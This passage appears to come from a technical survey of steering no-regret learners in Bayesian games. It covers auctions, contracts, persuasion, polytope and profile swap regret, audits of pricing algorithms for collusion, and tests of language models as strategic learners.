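In the games so far, the learner's payoffs depended only on the two players' actions. In an auction, a buyer's payoff also depends on how much the item is worth to the buyer, which is private information. Game theorists call this information the player's type, and a game with types is a Bayesian game. Here, the learner gets a new type each round from a distribution that both players know, but only the learner sees the type.

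With private information, the learner's strategy is a map from types to actions. In an auction with 5 possible values and 10 possible bids, there are $10^5=100{,}000$ such maps. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn by committing to one mixed strategy if the learner best-responds whatever its type. External regret compares the learner's payoff with that of the best single map, and the learner can keep this regret low by running a separate copy of Hedge for each type.

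*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves that running a separate copy of a no-swap-regret rule for each type does not prevent steering. The proof uses a version of the following auction.

### How a seller draws a buyer into overbidding

In an example from Braverman and colleagues, a buyer values an item at 1/4 in half of the rounds, at 1/2 in a quarter and at 1 in the remaining quarter. Fixed prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 each earn the seller $T/4$ over $T$ rounds, and no other fixed selling scheme earns more, by a theorem of Myerson's. The buyer's values add up to $T/2$ on average, so the seller can't expect to earn more than that.

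Suppose the seller accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 wins nothing, and a bid of 1 wins the item, which is free in the first half of the game and costs 1 in the second half. A mean-based buyer keeps a separate total for each value. The table shows these totals as if the buyer had the same value in every round. The last column accounts for how often each value occurs.

| Buyer's value | Total from bidding 1 after $T/2$ rounds | Change per round after that | Buyer bids 1 until | Seller earns |
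|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | $T/8$ | −3/4 | $2T/3$ | $T/12$ |
| 1/2 | $T/4$ | −1/2 | $T$ | $T/8$ |
| 1 | $T/2$ | 0 | $T$ | $T/8$ |

The seller earns $T/3$, a third more than with the best fixed price. When the buyer's value is 1/4 or 1/2, the buyer pays more than the item is worth because the free rounds still count in favor of bidding 1.

The seller would earn even more by adding a second option. A bid of 1 wins the item for free in the first $3T/8$ rounds and at a price of 1 after that. From round $T/2$ onward, a bid of 1/4 also wins, at a price just below 1/4. A buyer with a value of 1/4 has used up its gains from bidding 1 by round $T/2$ and moves to the lower bid. With a value of 1/2 it moves at round $2T/3$, and with a value of 1 it never moves. The buyer pays an average of about 1/4, 3/8 or 5/8 per round when its value is 1/4, 1/2 or 1, respectively, so the seller earns about $3T/8$.

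Braverman and colleagues prove that, with enough options, the seller can get arbitrarily close to the full $T/2$. Each option is cheap at first and expensive later. The seller times them so that the buyer always has a reason to buy but ends with almost no gain.

In the auction with two bids, Hedge is a no-swap-regret rule for each value, because the buyer has only two actions. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* shows that when the learner has low swap regret for each type separately, the optimizer can't earn more than it would if it could see the type and commit to a separate strategy for each one. But a seller who could see the buyer's value would charge that value and earn $T/2$, so this limit gives the buyer no protection.

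### Auctions that give no reason to overbid

The buyer could refuse to bid more than its value, which is reasonable in an ordinary first-price auction because the winner pays its own bid and overbidding never helps. Braverman and colleagues show that the seller can still earn more than it would from the best fixed price by lowering its reserve price over time.

In their example, a bid of 1/2 always wins, and a bid of 1/4 wins only after round $T/3$. With a value of 1/2, the buyer switches to the lower bid as soon as it starts to win. With a value of 1, the buyer has gained so much from bidding 1/2 by then that the lower bid's total gain catches up only at the end. The seller earns $7T/24$, or about $0.29T$.

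To find the most a seller can earn in this way, let $q_i$ be the probability of value $v_i$, with the values in increasing order. Let $x_i$ be the share of rounds in which a buyer with that value would get the item, and $u_i$ its average gain. The seller's best average revenue is then the solution of

$$\max_{x,u}\ \sum_i q_i\,(v_i x_i-u_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i\ge (v_i-v_j)\,x_j\ \text{ for } j<i,$$

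with every $u_i\ge0$ and every $x_i$ between 0 and 1. In an auction where buyers have no reason to misstate their values, the constraint would be $u_i\ge(v_i-v_j)x_j+u_j$, because a buyer who pretended to have value $v_j$ would also receive that buyer's gain. Without the $u_j$, the seller can leave the buyer with less. In the example, the maximum is exactly 7/24.

The size of this advantage depends on the distribution of the buyer's values. Braverman and colleagues describe distributions with highest value $H$ for which the best fixed price earns 1 per round, a falling reserve earns on the order of $\log\log H$, and the buyer's average value is on the order of $\log H$. As $H$ grows, the falling reserve earns a growing multiple of what the fixed price earns, but a shrinking share of the buyer's average value.

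### A rule that compares the buyer's bids across values

In the auction with free and expensive halves, a buyer with a value of 1/2 ends with a total gain of 0. If it had copied the bids it would have made with a value of 1/4, it would have stopped buying at round $2T/3$ and kept $T/6$. External and swap regret for a single value don't count this missed gain, because they compare the buyer's bids only with one fixed bid or with a rule that replaces each bid with another.

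Braverman and colleagues add this comparison to the learning rule. The buyer runs a separate copy of an ordinary no-regret rule for each value. Each copy chooses among the bids and one extra option for each lower value. If the copy for 1/2 picks the option for 1/4, the buyer draws its bid from the copy for 1/4 instead. That copy may pick the option for a still lower value, but the chain ends because each step moves to a lower value. After the round, the buyer updates only the copy for its actual value.

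With this rule, a buyer with a value of 1/2 also stops at round $2T/3$ in the example. The seller then earns $T/6$ between rounds $T/2$ and $2T/3$, and $T/12$ afterwards. The total is $T/4$, the same as it would have earned from a fixed price.

The rule works against every schedule, even if the seller reacts to the buyer's bids. If the buyer would not have gained by acting as if it had a lower value, its average purchases and payments approximately satisfy the constraints on an auction where nobody gains by understating their value. Myerson's theorem then limits the seller to its revenue from the best fixed price. With $m$ values and copies whose regret is at most $\delta$, the seller can exceed that revenue by at most order $m\sqrt{\delta T}$, which is sublinear in $T$.

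The same mathematics applies if many buyers with fixed values arrive at random and the seller can't tell them apart. But a buyer using this rule would then need to know how buyers with lower values would have bid.

### Several buyers

The protective rule extends to several buyers with independent values. Each copy then needs an option to imitate every value, including higher ones, so a chain of imitations can loop. The buyer can avoid following the chain by solving for a stationary distribution, as in Blum and Mansour's construction. If every buyer uses this rule, the seller can earn at most a sublinear amount more than by running Myerson's optimal auction every round.

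Extracting nearly all the value is harder with several buyers, because the item must go to the buyer who values it most, even in rounds when it is free. With one buyer, the seller can give the item away for much of the game without wasting any of its value. Cai and colleagues extended the full-extraction result to several buyers in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023). Guruganesh and colleagues call the known auctions of this kind impractical, because these auctions alternate between second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, and huge charges to the winner.

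### First-price auctions against another bidder

The optimizer in an auction may also be a rival bidder. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, study an optimizer bidding against one learner whose learning rule it knows. The learner wins ties. They prove that if the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, the optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value by a linear amount against any mean-based no-regret learner.

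For example, suppose the learner's value is 3, the optimizer's value is 4 and bids are whole numbers. The optimizer's best commitment is to bid 0 a third of the time, 1 a sixth of the time and 2 half the time. The learner then earns an average of 1 from bidding 0, 1 or 2, and if it bids 0 the optimizer earns $\tfrac16\times3+\tfrac12\times2=1.5$. The optimizer could instead bid 0 for the first third of the game, 1 for the next sixth and 2 for the rest. A learner that follows the leader bids 0 for the first half of the game. From then on, bidding 0 and bidding 1 have equal total payoffs, but the optimizer is bidding 2 and beats both. The total for bidding 2 reaches theirs only in the last round. The optimizer therefore still averages 1.5 and gains nothing from the timing.

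The same learners can become exploitable if their values are private and change from round to round. Rubinstein and Zhao construct an auction in which the optimizer can earn much more than the Stackelberg value against every mean-based learner.

A simpler case shows how this is possible. Suppose the only permitted bids are 0 and 1, the learner's value is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the optimizer's value is 5. If the optimizer bids 0 with probability $p$, a learner with value $v$ earns $vp$ from bidding 0 and $v-1$ from bidding 1. So a learner with value 2 bids 0 if $p\ge1/2$, and a learner with value 4 bids 0 if $p\ge3/4$. The optimizer earns 4 whenever it bids 1 and the learner bids 0. Its best commitments are $p=1/2$ and $p=3/4$, and both earn it 1 per round on average.

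Now let the optimizer bid 0 for the first half of the game and 1 for the second half.

| Part of the game | Optimizer bids | Learner with value 2 bids | Learner with value 4 bids | Optimizer earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next sixth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Last third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The optimizer's average payoff is 4/3, a third more than the Stackelberg value. Having only two bids would make the learner safe in an ordinary matrix game, but here it also has two possible values, which gives it four maps from values to bids.

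The learner's bids look fine when each value is considered separately. With a value of 2, it would have earned the same by always bidding 0 as by always bidding 1. But in the last third of the game, it kept bidding 0 at that value and won nothing, although it was already bidding 1 when its value was 4. Copying those bids when its value was 2 would have earned it 1 more in each such round. Its value is 2 half the time, so it missed a gain of about $T/6$.

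*Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) presents bidding rules that avoid exploitation by a strategic seller. The rules treat the choice of bid as a concave problem and solve it by gradient ascent, which moves step by step in the direction that would have raised the bidder's payoff. Their regret is of order $\sqrt T$ even if an adversary sets the highest competing bids, and no online rule can guarantee a lower order. The seller can't extract more on average than it would with the optimal selling mechanism. This guarantee limits the seller's revenue, so it doesn't directly answer Rubinstein and Zhao's question about a rival bidder.

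### Contracts that benefit both sides

In an employment contract, the worker's effort is hidden, and the employer sees only whether a project succeeds. With the free-fall contract described earlier, the employer exploits a mean-based worker by paying a generous share and then suddenly nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues show that the worker can still end up better off than under the best fixed contract.

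Suppose a success is worth 1 to the employer and the worker has four levels of effort.

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.19 | 0.7 |
| High | 0.40 | 1 |

The best fixed contract for the employer pays the worker 10% of the value of each success, just enough to induce low effort. The employer earns 0.36 per round, and the worker breaks even after costs. Inducing medium effort would require a 50% share and leave the employer 0.35, and inducing high effort would require 70% and leave the employer 0.30.

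Over 7,000 rounds, the employer could instead pay slightly more than 0.7 for the first 5,000 rounds and nothing for the last 2,000. A mean-based worker makes a high effort until the pay stops, then a medium effort until the end, when low effort would have earned it as much in total. The worker earns 1,500 in the paid rounds and loses 380 in the unpaid ones, so it ends with about 1,120 instead of 0. The employer earns about 2,900 instead of 2,520.

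A no-swap-regret worker would be worse off here, because the employer would have no reason to offer more than the fixed contract. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that such cases make up a set of positive measure among all contract problems, and that both players' gains over the best fixed contract can be arbitrarily large. In other contract problems the worker loses, and in the auction with full extraction a mean-based buyer is left with almost nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues leave open how to find the best plan when the worker has a private type, such as skill.

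### Persuasion

In persuasion problems, the optimizer has private information and sends the learner messages about it. Lin and Chen treat these problems, contracts and ordinary Stackelberg games as versions of a single principal-agent problem. They show that if the learner has low swap regret for each message it receives, the optimizer can't earn more than its best commitment would earn, plus an amount proportional to the learner's swap regret per round. This limit doesn't always hold against mean-based learners.

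For example, suppose a product is good in 30% of weeks, and only the seller knows which. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one. The seller's best commitment is to recommend every good product and three sevenths of the bad ones, so that a buyer who follows the advice breaks even. The seller then sells in 60% of weeks. The seller could also recommend only good products for 4,000 weeks and every product for the next 3,000. The buyer would gain 1,200 in the first period, lose it in the second, and buy in 4,200 of the 7,000 weeks, which is again 60%.

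The buyer is safe here because it chooses only between buying and not buying. With three or more actions, it would need a no-swap-regret rule for each message. Separate records are enough in persuasion because both players know which message the seller sent, but not in an auction, because the seller can't adapt its price to the buyer's value in that round.

### Polytope swap regret

To be safe in every Bayesian game, the learner needs a form of swap regret that considers all its types together. The simplest form treats each map from types to actions as a single action. In the auction with two bids, the learner used the map "bid 0 with either value" for two thirds of the game and "bid 1 only with value 4" for the rest. Replacing the second map with "bid 1 with either value" would have earned it $T/6$ more.

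This is straightforward if the learner uses one map at a time, but a learner usually chooses probabilities for each type separately. If it bids 0 or 1 with equal probability for each of two values, we could describe this as an even mixture of "always 0" and "always 1", or as an even mixture of the two maps that bid 0 for one value and 1 for the other. A substitution rule may change these two mixtures differently.

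Polytope swap regret resolves this in the learner's favor. Write $x_t$ for the learner's probabilities in round $t$, and $\rho_t$ for a mixture of maps that produces them. Let $\pi$ replace each map with another, and write $\pi(\rho_t)$ for the probabilities that result. Then

$$R_{\text{poly}}=\min_{\rho_1,\dots,\rho_T}\ \max_{\pi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_L(a_t,\pi(\rho_t))-u_L(a_t,x_t)\big],$$

where $u_L$ averages over the learner's types. The name comes from the polytope, a shape with flat sides, that contains all possible $x_t$ and has one corner for each map. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves that if this regret is sublinear, no optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value by a linear amount.

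The learner can achieve this by running an ordinary no-swap-regret rule over all the maps, but the number of maps grows exponentially with the number of types. With 100,000 maps and payoffs between 0 and 1, Blum and Mansour's construction would need about 5.8 billion rounds to guarantee regret of at most 0.01 per round. Rubinstein and Zhao shrink the problem somewhat for first-price auctions by leaving out strategies the learner doesn't need to consider.

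Linear swap regret is an alternative that requires less computation. It considers only substitutions that are linear in the learner's probabilities, such as "With value 2, bid as you would with value 4." The learner can achieve low linear swap regret efficiently, and this is necessary for safety but not sufficient. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* gives a game with two types and two actions in which an optimizer averages 0.7575 against a learner with low linear swap regret, above the Stackelberg value of 0.74.

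The same paper left open whether low polytope swap regret is necessary to prevent exploitation. Rubinstein and Zhao proved that it is, provided no type has negligible probability. If a rule has high polytope swap regret in one game, an optimizer can exploit the rule in some Bayesian game. They also showed that this second game must sometimes give the optimizer more actions than the first. A learner that knows which actions its opponent has may therefore be safe with a weaker guarantee.

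### Profile swap regret

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, identify that weaker guarantee. They summarize the whole game in one table,

$$\phi=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t\otimes\alpha_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the optimizer's mixed strategy in round $t$. In a Bayesian game, $\phi$ lists how often each pair of actions would have occurred for each of the learner's types. This is enough to calculate both players' average payoffs.

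Next, we split the table into parts, $\phi=\sum_k\lambda_k\,x_{(k)}\otimes\alpha_{(k)}$, where the weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1. In each part, the learner uses one set of probabilities, $x_{(k)}$, and the optimizer plays one mixed strategy, $\alpha_{(k)}$. The learner's regret in a part is how much more it would have earned by best-responding to $\alpha_{(k)}$. Profile swap regret is $T$ times the smallest weighted sum of these regrets over all such splits. The parts needn't correspond to actual periods of the game.

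In the auction with two bids, no split brings the regret to zero. With a value of 4, the learner bid 1 only in rounds where the optimizer also bid 1. So in any part where the learner bids 1 with a value of 4, the optimizer must always bid 1. These parts make up at least a third of the total, and in all of them the learner bids 0 with a value of 2, losing 1 each time. The profile swap regret is therefore at least $T/6$, and splitting the game at round $2T/3$ gives exactly $T/6$.

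If profile swap regret is zero, every part of the table is a commitment by the optimizer paired with a best response by the learner. The optimizer earns at most its Stackelberg value in each part, so its average can't exceed that value. If a learning rule allows a table with positive profile swap regret, some linear function separates that table from all the tables with zero regret. An optimizer whose payoffs match this function would earn more than its Stackelberg value. Therefore, when the two players' actions and the learner's payoffs are fixed, low profile swap regret is necessary and sufficient for the learner to be safe against every possible optimizer payoff function.

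This result assumes the learner sees the optimizer's moves. A bidder, for example, would need to see its rival's bids, not just what each of its own bids would have earned. For a learner that sees only its own possible payoffs, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that polytope swap regret is the right test.

| What the learner keeps low | Safe from steering? | Necessary for safety? | Efficient rule known? |
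|---|---|---|---|
| Swap regret for each type separately | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear swap regret | No | Yes | Yes |
| Profile swap regret | Yes | Yes, if the learner sees the optimizer's moves | Yes |
| Polytope swap regret | Yes | Only if the learner sees just its own payoffs | Not in general |

(The "necessary" column assumes that no type has negligible probability.)

### Keeping profile swap regret low

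The efficient rule for profile swap regret uses a single table $\phi$ instead of a record for every map. With 5 values and 10 bids for each player, the table has 500 entries. In each round, the learner chooses probabilities that steer the average table toward the set of tables with zero regret, whatever the optimizer does next. Blackwell's approachability theorem guarantees that this is possible if, for every optimizer strategy, the learner has a reply that would put the table in that set, and a best response is always such a reply.

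Calculating the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues avoid this calculation by extending others' technique for linear swap regret. Their rule runs in polynomial time and has profile swap regret of order $\sqrt T$. In a game of dimension $d$, an optimizer facing this rule can gain at most order $\sqrt{dT}$ over the Stackelberg value. They describe it as the first efficient rule with such a guarantee.

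The results also cover extensive-form games, in which players move several times and may learn something between moves, as in poker. A learner's plan in such a game gives the probabilities of its moves in every situation it might face. These plans also form a polytope, usually with exponentially many corners. If the learner treated each corner as an action and minimized ordinary swap regret, the number of rounds it needed would either grow with the number of corners or be exponential in the desired accuracy. Known lower bounds show that this is unavoidable for ordinary swap regret, but preventing steering is a weaker goal that doesn't require minimizing it.

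## Checking a running learner from its records

In a matrix game, we can calculate a learner's swap regret from its records. That regret puts an upper limit on what the optimizer gained in the recorded rounds, but it doesn't show how the learner would do against a different opponent.

### With full feedback

The log needs the learner's probabilities $x_t$ and the payoff $u_t(b)$ of every action in each round. The calculation has three steps.

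1. For each pair of actions, add up what the learner would have gained by playing $b'$ whenever it played $b$: $G(b,b')=\sum_t x_t(b)\,[u_t(b')-u_t(b)]$.
2. For each $b$, take the largest of these gains, or 0 if none is positive.
3. Add the results over all $b$.

The order of the rounds doesn't matter, because the joint distribution of the players' actions is enough to calculate both kinds of regret, as *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) points out. The expected counts for Hedge against the two-phase plan in the three-action game give the following result.

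| Learner played | Rounds against Top | Rounds against Bottom | Earned | Best substitute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4,325 | 501 | −69 | Right | 69 |
| Mid | 37 | 66 | 29 | None | 0 |
| Right | 638 | 4,433 | 0 | Mid | 3,795 |

Swap regret is therefore about 3,864, nearly all of it from Right, which limits the optimizer to about 7,730 in this game.

If the log contains the learner's actions but not its probabilities, we can replace $x_t(b)$ with 1 when the learner played $b$ and 0 otherwise. The result then includes some luck. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's that allows the opponent to react, gives an error of at most

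$$\sqrt{2T\,\big(K\ln K+\ln(2/\alpha)\big)}$$

with probability $1-\alpha$. For three actions and 95% confidence, this is about 374 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.037 per round. Over a million rounds it is 0.0037 per round.

### With bandit feedback

If the learner saw only the payoff of the action it played, we can estimate the payoffs as EXP3 does and use the estimates in the same three steps. Suppose the shop places a large order with probability 0.2 and would earn 1 from it every week. The estimate is 1/0.2 = 5 in weeks with a large order and 0 in the others, so it is correct on average.

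Rare actions make the estimates noisy. If every action has probability at least $m$, one round can change the error in a single $G(b,b')$ by up to $1/m+1$. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, apply Azuma's inequality to each pair and add up the errors for all $K$ actions. With payoffs of at most 1, the error per round is then at most

$$\delta=K\Big(\frac1m+1\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K^2/\alpha)}{T}} .$$

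The error bound $\delta$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as much data. With three actions, $m=0.05$ and 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 2.2 after 10,000 rounds, which is useless because regret can't exceed 1. It falls to 0.22 after a million rounds and 0.02 after 100 million. The bound is conservative, since the standard deviation of the estimate for any one pair is at most about 0.04 after 10,000 rounds.

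Noise also tends to raise the estimate, because step 2 picks whichever substitute looks best. A high estimate from a short log may therefore be due only to luck.

### An audit for pricing algorithms

Hartline, Long and Zhang developed this method for regulators who want to detect algorithms that keep prices above the competitive level. They treat a seller as non-collusive if it approximately best-responds to its market, and they check this by testing whether its swap regret, which they call calibrated regret, is low.

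For each round, the regulator needs the seller's price probabilities, the price it posted and the quantity it sold. The regulator also needs a range for the seller's cost, because profit depends on cost. It doesn't need the other sellers' prices or anyone's source code. The audit takes the lowest estimated regret over the costs in that range, adds the margin $\delta$, and passes the seller if the sum is at most twice a target $r$.

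With enough data, the audit passes a seller whose regret is at most $r$ and fails one whose regret is at least $2r$ at every plausible cost, each with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If the highest price is 1, enough data means

$$T\ \ge\ 2\ln\frac{2K^2}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{K}{r}\Big)^2\Big(\frac1m+1\Big)^2 .$$

With three prices, a minimum probability of 1%, a target of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the check needs about 430 million rounds. With ten prices, it needs 6.8 billion. A seller can reach the minimum probability by sometimes posting a random price, but this can raise its regret by as much as $Km$. For ten prices that is 0.1, twice the target. Lowering the minimum to 0.3% reduces the maximum increase to 0.03, but the check then needs about 74 billion rounds.

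*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes the requirement that a seller sometimes post every price. For a price the seller had no chance of posting in a given round, the audit uses the estimated demand at the next lower price it might have posted, since demand doesn't rise with price. If there is no such price, the audit assumes the highest possible demand. This gives the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller can't pass by leaving information out.

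They also show that a regulator without the price probabilities can estimate them from the prices in nearby rounds, if the probabilities change slowly. For Hedge with $\eta\approx0.0105$ over 10,000 rounds, their bound on the error in each probability is above 0.5, so this method also needs a much longer game and a smaller step size. They acknowledge that the audit is best suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

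### What a pass shows

A pass shows that, for some plausible cost, the seller responded well to its market in the recorded rounds. The result can depend heavily on which costs count as plausible. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers using Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, for a million rounds. Equilibrium prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail at its true cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible.

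Failing doesn't prove collusion either, because a seller that simply optimizes badly also has high regret.

An audit of external regret would miss more. In one example from the 2024 paper, one seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognize buyers with low valuations, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned the second seller more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and swap regret includes that gain. The 2025 paper shows that steering can have the same effect without private information. A seller that plans ahead can lead a mean-based seller to prices above equilibrium in a fixed share of the rounds. Both earn more than in equilibrium, and neither has external regret that grows linearly.

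A seller with low swap regret can also be led to high prices by another seller. But the leading seller must then have high swap regret, so a regulator that audits both will catch the leader.

### One record or every opponent

A record of one run against one opponent can't establish a no-swap-regret guarantee, which must hold against every possible opponent. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes the audit. Hartline and colleagues accept this because the audit is meant to assess outcomes rather than algorithms. Someone choosing a learning rule can't accept it, because the next run may turn out differently.

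The two-phase plan shows that low swap regret partway through a run can be misleading. After the 5,000 Top rounds, Hedge's swap regret is about 105 units, or 0.02 per round, while the safe rule, which runs a separate copy of Hedge for each action, has about 208. By round 10,000, Hedge's swap regret has grown to 3,864 and the safe rule's to about 270.

Checking the log throughout the game is still worthwhile. The three copies can't have swap regret above about 366 in this game, and Hedge's swap regret passes that figure around round 6,400. The optimizer is then only about 440 units ahead and has yet to make most of its profit.

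### Evidence from advertising auctions

Researchers have estimated the regret of real bidders, but mostly external regret. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) developed a method for search advertising, where an advertiser's value for a click is private. They look for all combinations of value and regret that could explain the advertiser's bids.

Suppose a higher bid would have won an advertiser another 20% of the auctions and cost it 0.10 more per auction on average. If the advertiser values a win at $v$, its regret is at least $0.2v-0.10$. If a lower bid would have lost it another 10% of the auctions and saved 0.08 per auction, its regret is also at least $0.08-0.1v$. The lowest regret that satisfies both conditions is 0.02 per auction, at a value of 0.6. Every other possible bid adds a similar condition. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017)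 applies the method to nine of the advertisers who changed their bids most often in each of six markets.

These estimates can also predict behavior. Hartline reports that the method in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2021) predicts bids after a change, such as a shift in supply, better than classical econometric methods do. This supports the idea that real bidders behave like learners, but low external regret doesn't show that an opponent can't steer them.

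None of these studies reports anyone deliberately steering a learner in a real market. Such steering would be hard to recognize from bidding data alone, because a seller that changes its reserve price may be responding to demand.

### Evidence from language models

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) tested language models in online learning problems and repeated games, and found that their regret can grow linearly. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varies how models receive the history of play in repeated routing games, for example whether they see other players' actions and whether they see their payoffs or their regret. These choices may also affect how a model plays, so a result for one prompt may not carry over to another.

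Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of exploitation in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*. They had four language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 scripted bots, and compared the results with data from 411 people. Some bots used patterns in the player's past moves to predict the next one, then played the move that beats it. These bots exploited the human players and GPT OSS 120B, but not the two Gemini 2.5 models or GPT 5.1.

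This tested predictability, since the bots didn't sacrifice early rounds to influence later play. Wang and colleagues measured win rates rather than regret. A win was worth 3 and a loss −1, so the players' payoffs didn't have a constant sum, although they describe the game as zero-sum.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) measures how far an opponent could exploit the mixed strategy a model chooses for a single game. Training on small games raised the success rate on larger ones from 2% to as much as 61%. A model that does well on this test could still be easy to steer in a repeated game.

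The training objective may determine which kind of learner a model becomes. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) analyzes a very small version of the architecture behind language models. Training it to reduce external regret can produce smoothed fictitious play, a close relative of Hedge that also follows past averages. Training it to reduce swap regret instead produces a rule that limits the regret from not having replaced each action with another. These are mathematical results about a minimal model, so they don't show how a full-sized language model would behave.

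### A stress test

Before using a learning rule, we can run it against scripted opponents in a game where the opponent is known to gain by steering the learner. The three-action game suits this test because its Stackelberg value is 0 and the best plan is known. One script follows that two-phase plan over 10,000 rounds, and another alternates between Top and Bottom every 500 rounds. The table compares ordinary Hedge with a version that restarts every 1,000 rounds and uses a step size suited to that length.

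| Learner | Two-phase: optimizer earns | Swap regret per round | Alternating: optimizer earns | Swap regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 7,385 | 0.39 | −2,260 | 0.02 |
| Hedge with restarts | −11,600 | below 0.01 | 4,800 | 0.29 |

Each learner looks safe against one script and loses badly to the other. The test should therefore include several block lengths, especially any that match the learner's restarts or memory. Testing only a fixed mixture of Top and Bottom is not enough because, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out, a profitable plan may push the learner's totals into states that a fixed commitment would never reach.

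A failed test shows that a rule is exploitable, but passing any number of tests doesn't show that it is safe. Hartline and colleagues make the same point about testing pricing algorithms on simulated inputs, quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. For a rule with a proven bound, the stress test mainly checks the code. If average swap regret over many runs is clearly above the bound, the program contains a mistake.

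Some tests are reassuring for the wrong reasons:

- **Short horizons.** With the step size retuned each time, the two-phase plan earns about 0.09 per round from Hedge over 100 rounds, 0.48 over 1,000 and 0.74 over 10,000. A short test can make an exploitable rule look almost safe.
- **Two-action games.** Every no-regret rule has low swap regret here, so the test can't distinguish Hedge from a safer rule.
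- **Zero-sum games.** Here, and in some other games such as the one between the shop and the wholesaler, even a no-regret learner with high swap regret is safe from steering.
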